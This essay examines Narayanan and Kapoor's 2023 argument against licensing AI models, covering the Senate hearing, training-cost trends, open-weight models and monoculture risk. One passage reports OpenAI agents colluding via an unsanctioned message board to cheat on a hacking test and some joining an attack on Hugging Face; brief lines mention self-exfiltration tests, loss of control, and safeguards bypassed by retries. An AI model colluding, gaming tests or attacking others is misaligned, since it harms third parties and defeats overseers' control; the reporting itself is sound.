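# Narayanan and Kapoor's 2023 argument against licensing AI models

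## The licensing proposals of 2023 and the post that opposed them

Under a licensing system for artificial intelligence, a company would need the government's permission before training, releasing or operating an AI model, and the government could refuse or revoke that permission. The United States had no such system in early 2023. By that summer, several senators and the heads of some of the largest AI companies wanted one, at least for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at any given time. ChatGPT, the chatbot that set off the discussion, had been out for about half a year.

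Arvind Narayanan, a professor of computer science at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor, then a doctoral student there, thought licensing AI models was a mistake. On June 10, 2023, they published *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* on AI Snake Oil, their blog criticizing inflated claims about AI. Most of what the short post opposes had come up at a Senate hearing less than four weeks earlier.

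### The hearing of May 16, 2023

A subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee called three witnesses: Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Christina Montgomery, the chief privacy and trust officer of IBM; and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a persistent critic of current AI. Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall large companies coming to the Senate to plead for regulation.

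In his written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) asked the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models "above a crucial threshold of capabilities." When he read his opening statement aloud, he said "licensing and testing requirements," according to the rush transcript by Hendrix (2023), *Transcript*. He left out registration, perhaps by a small slip, but a registration law would be very different from a licensing law.

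Senator Lindsey Graham wanted AI tools to require a license, just as nuclear power plants need one from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. When he asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about the idea, Altman replied, "We've been calling for this." Graham then described an agency that "issues them a license and can take it away," so that a careless company could lose its business. Altman said, "Clearly, that should be part of what an agency can do" (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I.*, 2024).

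Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three concrete reforms. Altman proposed a new agency with the power to grant and revoke licenses, tests that a model must pass before anyone deploys it, and audits by independent experts. One of the tests would check whether a model can copy itself and escape onto outside computers. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted licenses for capabilities that might come on the way to artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work), not for what models could do in 2023.

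Montgomery asked Congress to regulate how people use the technology rather than the technology itself, an approach she called precision regulation. Congress would define the high-risk uses, and companies active in those areas would have to assess the impact of their systems and test them for bias. Hirono doubted that this would be enough, since the same tool can write a joke or help with election fraud. Montgomery told Graham that she saw no need for a new agency but conceded that some tools might "potentially" need a license. She later agreed with Senator Cory Booker that one could imagine the need for a nimble specialist agency. In an opinion piece after the hearing, Montgomery (2023) again argued that Congress should use the agencies it has and "not create something new from scratch."

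She was in the minority that day. The law firm Pillsbury listed Durbin, Graham, Booker and Peter Welch among the senators who supported an AI agency. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* recounts that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, soon took a position like Altman's.

### What a license could cover

People at the hearing used "licensing" to mean several different rules. A hypothetical company, Larkspur, illustrates the differences. It plans to train a large model over ninety days and then sell access to it online.

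If the law requires a license to train, Larkspur must apply before the run begins. There is no model to test yet, so officials can judge only the company's security, plans and record. If they refuse, the model is never built. If the law instead requires a license to release, Larkspur can train any model it likes but must show officials the finished model and its test results before selling it. A refusal keeps the model off the market, but it stays on Larkspur's servers, where a thief might copy it.

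A license to operate lasts as long as the service does. If the model turns out to be dangerous in its second year, the agency withdraws the license and Larkspur has to switch the model off. This works only while Larkspur holds the sole copy. If the company had published an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, the agency could punish Larkspur but could not recall the copies.

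Registration requires much less. Larkspur tells the government about its model and goes ahead without waiting for an answer. Officials learn that the model exists but gain no power to stop it. The Stanford essay *AI Regulation* therefore treats registration and licensing as separate proposals, alongside disclosure and auditing. Montgomery's rules would apply to uses of the model, such as deciding who gets a loan, and not to the training run.

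All of this leaves open which developers need a license in the first place. A compute threshold draws the line by the amount of computation that goes into training. Suppose the law sets it at 10^25 operations, and Larkspur means to run 10,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so:

10,000 × (4 × 10^14) × (7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 3 × 10^25 operations

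Larkspur knows before it starts that it needs a license. But if its researchers then find a method that gives the same result with a quarter of the computation, the total drops to about 0.8 × 10^25, which puts an equally capable model below the licensing threshold.

A capability threshold is based on what a model can do, such as help someone design a new pathogen. That is closer to what people fear. But Larkspur cannot be sure whether its model crosses the threshold until it has trained and tested it, so a capability threshold is hard to combine with a license to train. Altman's written testimony asked for roughly that combination.

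Kapoor and Narayanan write that "OpenAI and others" had proposed requiring licenses above a certain level of training compute. This is half right, because OpenAI had suggested a compute threshold, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, preferred one based on capabilities. His written testimony mentioned only capabilities. When Senator Jon Ossoff asked what exactly a law should cover, Altman said that the "easiest" way would be to go by compute, though he was not sure it was the best. The number would have to change, he said, and come down as people discovered more efficient algorithms. He thought a capability threshold would be harder to write but more accurate, and suggested that it could cover models that can manipulate people's beliefs and models that could help create novel biological agents. Six days later, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) proposed an international authority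 over any effort above "a certain capability (or resources like compute) threshold."

Nobody had a finished definition of a highly capable model. Microsoft conceded in its licensing blueprint that defining the term would be one of the first challenges, according to Axios' *Battle brewing over AI licensing* (2023). Altman's *Questions for the Record* (2023) still listed the definition among the "many open questions" on June 22, twelve days after the post came out.

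### Why its advocates wanted licensing

Supporters of licensing mainly wanted someone outside the company to examine a model before its public release. Marcus compared this to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a drug may go on sale. A developer would have to make a safety case, explaining why the benefits outweigh the harms, and outside scientists would review it. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) call this type of system approval regulation, in which the state requires a minimum of experiments and makes its permission depend on them. They doubt that a simple version would suit frontier models, partly because the product is hard to define.

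Oversight was another reason. In his written answers, Altman said that disclosure would give policymakers the "necessary visibility" into the frontier, and he pointed out that governments already license air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking. When Booker asked him about corporate concentration, Altman said that it brought both benefits and danger. The benefit he meant was that regulators would have fewer frontier developers to watch closely.

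Graham's whole line of questioning led up to the threat of losing a license. A rich company can pay a fine and carry on, but it cannot operate without a required license.

A much larger fear underlay some advocates' practical reasons. OpenAI's post of May 22 gave "the possibility of existential risk" as a reason to act early. OpenAI wanted its proposed authority to focus on that risk and let individual countries decide questions such as what an AI may say. Later, after Senators Blumenthal and Hawley had put forward a licensing plan, the advocacy groups Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute backed a similar one in *Licensing For A Better Future* (2023). They warned that people might struggle to control an AI that surpassed them at most tasks.

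Licensing also drew objections at the hearing, some from its supporters. Marcus warned of regulatory capture, in which an industry controls its regulator or the regulator's rules, and said that heavy requirements could "keep out the little players." Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, thought that agencies usually end up captured and preferred to let injured people sue.

Altman later stopped advocating licensing. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, he was asked about a European-style "heavy-handed prior approval" process and said it would be "disastrous," according to a machine transcript from Coconote. A license is a form of prior government approval, which he had asked for two years earlier. In the summary above its transcript of the hearing, Tech Policy Press reports that he rejected any requirement that developers vet their own systems before release, which goes further than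 the question did.

### The argument of the post

Kapoor and Narayanan call the aim of licensing non-proliferation, a policy of limiting who can build or obtain a dangerous technology. Laid out in steps, their argument goes like this:

1. Under licensing, only approved organizations may build state-of-the-art models. Advocates expect this to let the government contain harmful models and guide how developers build and deploy the rest.
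2. Malicious developers can ignore the requirement and train models anyway, so the government needs a way to find them.
3. The suggested way is to watch data centers, which would report any customer whose computing use passes a certain level.
4. The cost of training a model of any given capability keeps falling, because hardware gets cheaper and algorithms get better. The know-how is already widespread.
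5. Surveillance would therefore have to become ever more draconian, with unprecedented cooperation between countries. Licensing only the most powerful models might be more feasible, but unless every capable developer complied voluntarily it would still take extraordinary government powers, and it would gain a few years at most.
6. Meanwhile only a handful of companies could develop state-of-the-art models, in an industry that already favors a few large firms.
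7. That concentration would affect five major AI risks, from security flaws that thousands of apps share to regulatory capture, and may make them worse.
8. Licensing is therefore neither feasible nor effective. It would be better for a diverse group of academics, companies and nonprofits to develop and evaluate the most capable models.

In steps 2 to 5, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that licensing would fail, and in steps 6 and 7 they argue that it would do harm. Either half could be right even if the other were wrong. The two halves rest on slightly different assumptions, since developers evade the rule in the first and the rule keeps competitors out in the second. Both can happen at once if honest firms obey the rule and malicious ones don't.

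Both sides largely accepted step 4. In OpenAI's post of May 22, Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the cost of building superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, was falling every year while the number of builders rose. They thought stopping its development would take "something like a global surveillance regime," and even that might not work. They concluded that companies should keep building, under inspection. Kapoor and Narayanan saw much the same facts as a reason to expect inspection to fail.

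The post opens by comparing non-proliferation in AI to the policies on nuclear weapons and human cloning, but doesn't develop the comparison. The two cases work differently. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make, and inspectors can look for the plants that make them, so governments can slow the spread of bombs even though the basic physics is in textbooks. Cloning has no comparably scarce ingredient, and restraint depends on legal bans and scientists' unwillingness to try. The nearest thing to uranium in AI is the specialized chip. When Durbin raised the problem of developers abroad, Altman cited the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, as a precedent and pointed to the chip supply chain as a means of control.

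Graham and Welch, by contrast, talked about nuclear reactors. A reactor license is meant to make a plant safe, and any number of companies may hold one, whereas non-proliferation succeeds when few hold the technology at all. Kapoor and Narayanan describe licensing as a non-proliferation policy, specifically one that requires a license to train models. They had some grounds for this, since Hawley had brought up the atom bomb and Senator Chris Coons had said he worried about proliferation. But someone could accept much of their argument and still want reactor-style safety checks before a model is released.

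Kapoor and Narayanan never name the hearing or Altman. They mention the Future of Life Institute's open letter, which asked for a six-month pause on training models bigger than GPT-4, OpenAI's best at the time. They do not discuss human extinction or the loss of control over AI, although OpenAI had given existential risk as its reason for wanting an inspectorate. The omission matters most for step 5. If the worry is that every employer will screen résumés with the same model, "a few years of time" is little to gain from a surveillance system. But for someone who fears that an uncontrollable AI could arrive within a decade, a few years might be the best available option, and Kapoor and Narayanan do not say why that person should reject it.

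## Whether licensing could be enforced

Kapoor and Narayanan start from the point that a developer who wants to build a dangerous model in secret will not apply for a license. They are right, but every licensing system has this problem. Governments license pilots and drugmakers even though some people fly planes or sell drugs without permission. It is harder to say whether a government could find developers who never applied, and for how many years it could keep doing so.

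### Finding the unlicensed

If data centers had begun reporting their heaviest users in 2023, the largest would have been easy to identify. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites a press report that GPT-4 cost up to $100 million to train. The post gives Amazon's cloud prices for one A100, then a standard AI chip, as $1.44 to $4.10 an hour. At those prices, $100 million rents between 11,000 and 32,000 chips continuously for ninety days. Few customers rent on that scale. Pilz and colleagues also thought it likely that a small number of cloud companies owned a large fraction of all AI computing power, so a reporting rule set near the frontier would have affected almost nobody.

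It would have missed a developer who owned its chips, unless the law made owners report too, and it would have missed one who rented them in a country that didn't cooperate. Kapoor and Narayanan's main objection, though, is that the reporting line could not stay near $100 million. Their example is Falcon, in June 2023 one of the most capable open-weight language models. Its developers used 384 A100s for 60 days:

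384 × 60 × 24 = 552,960 GPU-hours

The total is about $0.8 million at $1.44 per GPU-hour (one chip working for one hour) and $2.27 million at $4.10. The post's estimate of less than $1 million therefore requires a price below about $1.81. That is plausible, since bulk buyers usually pay less than the hourly rate, as stated in the post's footnote.

But the sum covers only the rent for the final training run. It omits salaries, the collection and cleaning of the training text, trial runs, failed runs, and any testing and tuning afterward. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) note in *Frontier AI Regulation* that there were no estimates of the total cost of producing a frontier model, only of the cost of computation. Falcon showed that a fairly small organization could afford to train a good language model, but it was not a frontier model and was much less capable than GPT-4. Enforcement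 depends on how soon a model as good as GPT-4 would cost as little as Falcon did.

### How fast training gets cheaper

Narayanan and Kapoor respond with a figure from computer vision, where training an image classifier to the same performance became "44 times cheaper" between 2012 and 2019. The number matches the main result of Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), but they measured computation, not price. They counted the operations that successive designs needed to match AlexNet, a classifier from 2012. The factor drops from 44 to 30 if one counts only the first 62 of AlexNet's 90 passes through the training images, after which it had almost reached its final accuracy.

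The slip weakens Kapoor and Narayanan's own case, because chips also got cheaper. OpenAI, which published the research, estimated that Moore's law (the steady shrinking of transistors) would cut costs 11-fold over the same period. If the two gains multiply, the price fell by a factor of more than 400. Pilz and colleagues give actual prices for a different classifier, which cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

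A 44-fold fall in seven years means that the required computation halved about every 15 months. Reducing the cost of a run from $100 million to $1 million takes 6.6 halvings. At that pace, this would take about 8.5 years, rather longer than the "few years" given in the post.

Progress has been faster for language models. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) analyzed more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14. The computing power that a dollar buys doubled about every two years, according to the hardware research that Pilz and colleagues cite. Together, these trends halve the cost of a given performance about every six months.

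| What gets cheaper | Halving time | Time from $100 million to $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition, computation only | 15 months | 8.5 years |
| Language models, computation only | 8 months (5–14) | 4.4 years (2.8–7.8) |
| Language models, computation and chip prices | 6 months (4–9) | 3.3 years (2.3–4.9) |

The falling cost of matching GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, provides a rough check on the last row. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in cloud computing to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to get the same performance for a tenth of the price. At that pace, the price would fall a hundredfold in four years. So "a few years" was a good estimate for language models, although the evidence in the post was weaker than this.

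Whether the pace will last is less certain. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that most of the historical gains came from very few changes. The switch from the LSTM, an older kind of network, to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, accounts for 72% of the gain at 2023 levels of computation, measured on a logarithmic scale. A better split of the computing budget between model size and training data accounts for most of the rest. Both changes were complete before the post came out and cannot be repeated.

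The same researchers found that the gains depend on scale. For a run of 10^16 operations, algorithms may have improved only 20-fold, less than hardware did. That run is so small that one of Larkspur's chips would finish it in 25 seconds, so we can infer little from it about what $1 million can buy. The broader finding matters more for a regulator, because if progress comes in jumps, an agency could go several years without needing to lower its threshold and then find it far too high within months.

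### The advocates' replies

*Frontier AI Regulation* appeared in July 2023, a month after the post. Its 24 authors came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, universities and policy institutes, and it is probably the fullest case for licensing from that summer. They agreed that models spread quickly. Other groups commonly matched or beat a new result within one to two years. When Meta gave researchers access to its LLaMA model in February 2023, users posted the weights on several websites within a week.

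They concluded from this that safety rules have to apply before a model leaves its developer. They discussed a license to deploy a frontier model widely, which a company would keep as long as it met safety standards. They thought this might not be enough on its own, because models could be stolen and developers tend to use new ones internally first. A license to develop could therefore require good security against theft and a risk assessment before each training run. The United States already regulates some research this way. Experimental aircraft need a special certificate before anyone tests them, and laboratories that hold certain pathogens must register and submit to inspection.

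Anderljung and colleagues argued that licensing was warranted only for the riskiest activities, where other rules looked inadequate, and that imposing it on the models of 2023 might be excessive. They also conceded much of Kapoor and Narayanan's point about cost. Their scheme partly assumed that highly capable models would stay expensive to develop. They wrote that if millions of people could build one, it might make more sense to regulate how people use such models and to defend against dangerous uses.

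"Frontier AI Regulation" gives little detail on how to catch someone who never applies for a license. Its penalties are fines, public naming and exclusion from the market, which would deter a company with customers more than a criminal. Markus Anderljung, its lead author, went further in reply to an online critic who had called the proposals unambitious. He thought something like licensing or pre-approval would be necessary for deployments, and ideally for decisions to train particularly risky models as well. He suggested that cloud companies might have to check that a customer buying more than a certain amount of computing held a license, or confirm that the customer was not training a model above a certain size. This is much the same monitoring that Kapoor and Narayanan thought would become draconian. Anderljung added that he was unsure about many things, including whether it was wise to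 regulate while the safety requirements were so undeveloped.

Another co-author, Justin Bullock, told the same critic that he knew of no way to prevent every violation, and that models at the time and in the very near future did not require it. The aim was to have an ordinary regulatory process running before anyone built a model capable of killing everyone. This is a sensible answer for most harms, where catching nine offenders in ten is a good result. It works much less well for a model that could kill everyone if it escaped control once, and Bullock's reply does not address what should happen when such models arrive.

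Kapoor and Narayanan's enforcement argument is about people who evade the rule. One reply is that a license also binds the companies that apply for one, and those companies build the most capable models. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, summarizes what the evaluators METR and Redwood Research learned about an incident at OpenAI. They found that in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents, AI programs working in separate test environments, used an unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat on a hacking test, and 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Nobody needed to search data centers to find the developer. The main model in the attack was an internal one, so a license to release models would not have covered it. A license to train might have let inspectors set conditions on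 how OpenAI tested the model, though it is unclear whether they would have thought of the right ones.

Pilz and colleagues offer the best answer to the claim that licensing only buys time. They write the performance of a model as

performance = f_a(f_h(i))

where *i* is the money spent on training, *f_h* converts money into operations, and *f_a* converts operations into performance. As chips and algorithms improve, both functions rise. This has two consequences. A given performance costs less, so more people can reach it (the access effect), and a given budget buys more performance (the performance effect).

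Kapoor and Narayanan describe how falling training costs let more people train a given model, but leave out that they also let leading companies do more with the same budget. If anyone with $1 million can, after 3.3 years, train what once took $100 million, a company that still spends $100 million gets the equivalent of a hundred times as much computation as before. The leaders also raise their budgets, and they increasingly keep their methods secret, which weakens the post's premise that the know-how is widespread. OpenAI published the architecture and training details of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing comparable about GPT-4.

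If the biggest spenders usually reach a new capability first, a regulator who watches only them will usually see a dangerous capability before it spreads. The delay of a few years then recurs with each new capability, as long as the regulator keeps raising its threshold as the frontier advances. Governments could use each delay to prepare, for instance by having software companies patch the flaws a new model can find, or by requiring DNA suppliers to screen orders. Pilz and colleagues claim only that such oversight can address the most severe risks "at least for a time."

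Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that a head start helps little if a capability favors attackers. Even a very good biological model might not find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one. Some dangerous models may also be cheap to train. AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, took about a thousandth of the computation of GPT-3, and similar tools might help someone design a pathogen. If models above some level of capability turn out to be uncontrollable, cheaper training makes it increasingly likely that somebody will build one, however well the first few companies behave. Pilz and colleagues think a long pause might then need global coordination and strict oversight of computing, and that even these might not be enough. In this worst case, they largely share Kapoor and Narayanan's doubts about feasibility, but they think governments may have to try anyway.

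### What the open-weight models show

By late 2026, there was data to test these claims. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when a publicly available closed model had first matched each leading open-weight model's score on a combined index of tests. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

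Open-weight models lag further behind in cybersecurity, where the danger is more immediate. In October 2026, Epoch AI's research list *Open-weight models* put the lag at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, the leading open model. In July, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, had put it at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2, released in June, had cyber skills similar to those of a closed model from February.

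The estimated gap depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison on 17 benchmarks made after January 2025, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. Raschka also points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. Still, all of these estimates are under a year.

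Kapoor and Narayanan allowed that licensing could work for a few years, but open-weight models lag by only months. This is less damaging to licensing than it first appears, because cheap training cannot be the main explanation. By the calculation above, the cost of a given performance takes more than three years to fall from $100 million to $1 million, and the open-weight models arrived far sooner. They came from large, well-known developers that spent heavily on training and then gave the models away. Amazon is one of the biggest companies in the world, and an earlier version of Kimi, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot, had 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Shen (2026), in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*.

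Once a developer publishes a model's weights, others can use the model without training it themselves. A criminal who downloads GLM-5.3 never appears in a data center's report of large training runs, however low the reporting threshold. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes that were public but not yet delivered to users into working attacks for about $1,000 each. AISI found that another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, refused hacking tasks only occasionally despite its built-in safeguards, and that a few repeat attempts got past the refusals.

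Preventing the spread of models is much easier when they spread through published weights than through cheap training. A government only has to stop a few well-known companies before they publish, rather than find unknown people among the growing number who can train a model. Requiring a license to release weights would be a natural way to do this, provided the government can enforce it against those companies.

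The US could enforce a licensing requirement against Amazon but not against Moonshot, Z.ai or DeepSeek, at least when they train and publish in China. If the US government had refused Amazon permission to publish Ergo, the best open-weight model would still have been Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the overall lag would still have been three months. Anderljung and colleagues suggested that countries deal with foreign developers by regulating which models people there may use, since companies want access to the market. That could keep a Chinese model out of American banks and hospitals, but it would hardly deter someone who wanted to use the model for a crime.

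American rules might still slow Chinese developers indirectly, because one way to catch up is to train on another model's answers. In March 2023, Stanford researchers used the output of an OpenAI model to tune LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT for less than $600, although later tests showed that the imitation fell well short of the original. If Moonshot trains Kimi on the answers of American models, a license that delayed those models would delay Kimi too. Otherwise, the Chinese lag limits how long an American review can be useful. If an agency held back a new closed model for more than about three months, a Chinese model of equal ability might come out first, free to download and not reviewed by the agency.

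## Whether licensing would concentrate power and increase risk

Kapoor and Narayanan would oppose a licensing law even if a government could enforce it perfectly. They argue in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* that licensing would leave only a handful of companies able to build the best models. More people and businesses would then depend on each company, so a flaw or bias in one model would do more damage.

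Training costs already keep most organizations away from the frontier. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the cost of a frontier system at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars and counts five to ten American firms that build them. None of those firms needed a license. If a licensing law cut the number from eight to six, that would be a real loss of competition, but most of the concentration would have existed without the law.

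The number of companies at the frontier also differs from the number of models that people use. An employer can sort résumés with a small model that a law aimed at the frontier would not cover. And even if fifty models are available, thousands of apps may choose the same one because it is the best value. So it makes sense to ask what a license would add to each of Kapoor and Narayanan's five risks.

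### Shared flaws and shared decisions

Two of the risks come from monoculture, the dependence of many applications on the same model. If thousands of apps run on one model, an attacker who learns to manipulate it can attack all of them. Thousands of apps already ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 when the post came out, even though there was no licensing law.

If 1,000 apps run on one model that has a 5% chance of developing a serious flaw in a given year, the expected damage is 50 broken apps a year, but nothing happens in most years and all 1,000 apps break in a bad one. If the apps are spread evenly over ten models, each with the same 5% chance, the expected damage is still 50 apps, but there is a 40% chance that at least one group of 100 breaks and almost no chance that they all do. That is an improvement if society copes better with several small failures than with one huge one, as it usually does.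 But these odds hold only if the flaws are independent, and ten companies that train on similar text with similar methods may well make similar mistakes.

The hiring example is about decisions rather than attacks. If ten employers buy the same screening tool, all ten will reject an applicant it scores poorly. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied this with data from pymetrics, a company that scores applicants on how they play online games. From December 2018 to December 2022, pymetrics processed about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. On average, its software did not recommend 41.8% of applications. With about 2,400 applications per position, recruiters were unlikely to look further at the ones it did not recommend.

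Take 41.8% as the chance that any one tool rejects an applicant. The chance of ten rejections from ten employers is then:

Ten independent tools: 0.418^10 ≈ 0.00016, or about 1 in 6,100

One shared tool: 0.418, or about 2 in 5

The real figure fell in between, with 4% of the people who applied to ten positions rejected from all ten. Some positions are stricter than others, so 1 in 6,100 is too low a baseline, but Bommasani and colleagues still found more blanket rejections than chance would predict. In a simulation, applicants needed 25 applications to bring the risk of rejection everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. Every applicant would have won a recommendation from at least one pymetrics model, so the blanket rejections were not due to some people being unsuited to every job.

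The employers did not strictly share one tool, because pymetrics trained its models for each client, using at least 50 of the client's current employees as examples of success. Still, 42 of the models served more than one company, and twelve of the games were the same for every position. Pymetrics also reused an applicant's results for 330 days, so playing badly once could affect every application screened by pymetrics for most of a year.

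None of this involved a frontier model or a license. The monoculture arose because many employers bought from the same vendor. Licensing might add to it if vendors came to depend on a few licensed models, but that is uncertain. Bommasani (2022) found in *Picking on the Same Person* that sharing training data reliably made outcomes more alike. Sharing a foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to many tasks, had mixed effects that depended on the method of adaptation. So two employers with the same licensed model could reach different decisions, and having more developers would do less to reduce the monoculture if they all trained on the same data.

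Researchers also disagree about how much monoculture harms job seekers. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that when the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people go without one whatever tools employers use. For example, if two firms hire one person each, in turn, from three candidates, each candidate has a one in three chance of missing out whether or not the firms share a ranking. A given candidate misses out in two of the six possible shared rankings, and in 12 of the 36 possible combinations of separate rankings.

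This is a good answer to the fear that shared tools raise unemployment, but a weaker one for the person ranked last. A shared tool will probably rank the same person last again next year, while varied tools spread the bad luck among more people. Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously the objection that a shared tool wastes information, since one firm can catch another's mistake when each judges for itself. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, had already shown that a shared algorithm carries risks even when it is more accurate and nothing unexpected happens.

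Hedden and Raghavan also suggest that a monoculture might make discrimination easier to detect, because there is only one algorithm to check. The pymetrics data partly supports them. It let Bommasani and colleagues check 156 employers at once, but only after pymetrics agreed to share it. The company's own researchers had averaged over all applications and found no racial gaps large enough to prompt scrutiny under US employment law. Bommasani and colleagues checked each position separately and found that 10.6% of positions disadvantaged Black applicants by the government's standard.

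### Speech, opinions and capture

Kapoor and Narayanan compare chatbots to social media. If most people use models from a few providers, those providers gain outsized power over the Overton window, the range of views people can express without seeming extreme, because they decide what their chatbots will discuss. They could also shift opinions directly. A chatbot that leans slightly one way may move each user only a little, but if everyone uses it, those shifts all go in the same direction. If people use several chatbots that lean different ways, each user is still swayed, but the effects partly cancel out across the population.

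Licensing is probably not the main cause of concentration, since American social media platforms became dominant without needing licenses. A licensing law would matter most for people who leave the big providers and run an open-weight model, which they can modify to discuss whatever they like. Even they would lose little if the law covered only frontier models, because older models can discuss politics well.

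Licensing could threaten speech in another way, which Kapoor and Narayanan don't mention. An official who can revoke a company's license can pressure the company over what its chatbot says. That danger would exist no matter how many companies held licenses.

The same is true of regulatory capture, where I think Kapoor and Narayanan's case is strongest.

Narayanan and Kapoor go too far in calling lobbying for licenses regulatory capture in itself, since a company can ask for a rule for good reasons. But a licensing agency gives an industry something valuable to control. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) consider licensing particularly prone to capture, and cite research that links lobbying by physicians' groups to a higher chance that a state licenses health care occupations. Kapoor and Narayanan add that licensed companies could dismiss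 their critics as outsiders who lack expertise. Training a frontier model is already so expensive that few outsiders have worked on one. Licensing would make their lack of experience matter more, because the agency would need advice on which companies to license.

### Mowshowitz's reply

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly AI newsletter, responded to the post within days. In *AI #16* (2023), he noted that people who call licensing unenforceable also tend to say it stifles competition, and he thought it "really very hard for both of them to be true at once." He allowed one exception, in which a rule harms other developers but not enough to stop them.

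That exception is broad. A commenter on his newsletter compared licensing to the American restrictions on opiates, which reduced the number of people who got the drugs legally but drove many others to illegal dealers. Suppose that 20 groups can train a certain kind of model, and two of them would ignore a licensing law. If five of the others get licenses and 13 give up, the law cuts the number of lawful developers from 18 to five without stopping either of the groups it most needed to stop. Guha and colleagues also argue that AI licensing would be easy to evade and bad for competition.

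Mowshowitz still has a point about degree. Licensed companies can charge high prices only if their customers have no alternative. When training is expensive, a license is fairly easy to enforce and keeps competitors out. Once training is cheap and unlicensed models are widely available, enforcement fails, but licensed companies also lose much of their market power. They would keep some of it, because banks and hospitals would probably still buy from licensed suppliers. Kapoor and Narayanan's two objections, that licensing is hard to enforce and that it concentrates power, can therefore both be true, but they are unlikely to be strongest at the same time.

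His more serious criticism was that the concerns about concentration and security "do not engage with the logic behind the relevant extinction risks." Another commenter on his newsletter compared each independent group trying to build very powerful AI to a ticket in a lottery that could kill everyone. If each developer had a 1% chance of losing control of such a model, five developers would bring the total risk to about 5%, and fifty would bring it to about 40%. The numbers are invented, and a few dominant companies might be more careless than many competing ones. But on this view, variety among developers is dangerous even though it helps against shared security flaws. Someone who takes extinction risk seriously could accept everything Kapoor and Narayanan say about hiring and chatbots and still want fewer developers.

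### Whether better design would help

A law could try to avoid concentration by exempting small companies. Guha and colleagues show why this matters with figures from medicine, where the median cost of bringing a new drug to market was $1.141 billion in a study of 63 products that the FDA approved between 2009 and 2018. Carpenter and Ezell explain that the main cost of approval regulation is the experiments a company must run before the agency decides. If the required tests for an AI model cost $20 million, they would add 2% to the cost of a $1 billion model. The same tests would cost twenty times as much as training a model like Falcon, which cost perhaps $1 million to train.

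In July 2023, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham introduced a bill that would require only dominant platforms, defined by their users and sales, to get licenses. Guha and colleagues object that OpenAI was fairly obscure before it released ChatGPT, so a law based on market size would have missed it.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead use spending to decide which developers to regulate. Their sample law covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. This would exempt start-ups, and a company could not avoid the rules by keeping each model just under a compute threshold. They note that OpenAI's o1-mini outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although it almost certainly fell below the threshold in a 2024 California bill. They do not say that these large developers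 should need a license, and the rules could range from simple disclosure to the constant inspection that nuclear plants face.

This is probably the best available answer to the worry about entry barriers, but it gives up some safety. They admit that if models well behind the frontier become dangerous, a rule for big spenders won't cover them, and that they have no "very good answer" for how to regulate those models. The rule also does little to prevent regulatory capture. Five to ten rich companies may be easier for an agency to watch, but with so few of them, they will also more easily agree on what they want from it.

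Much then depends on whether the agency has its own experts. Guha and colleagues point to the FDA, which had approved 950 medical devices that use AI by August 2024 and learned a good deal from doing so. But a general-purpose model, unlike a medical device, has no known purpose to test it against. Developers also update their models often, and the agency would have to decide which updates need a new license. Guha and colleagues doubt that the government could hire and keep enough technical staff. Without such staff, the agency would have to rely on the companies' own explanations.

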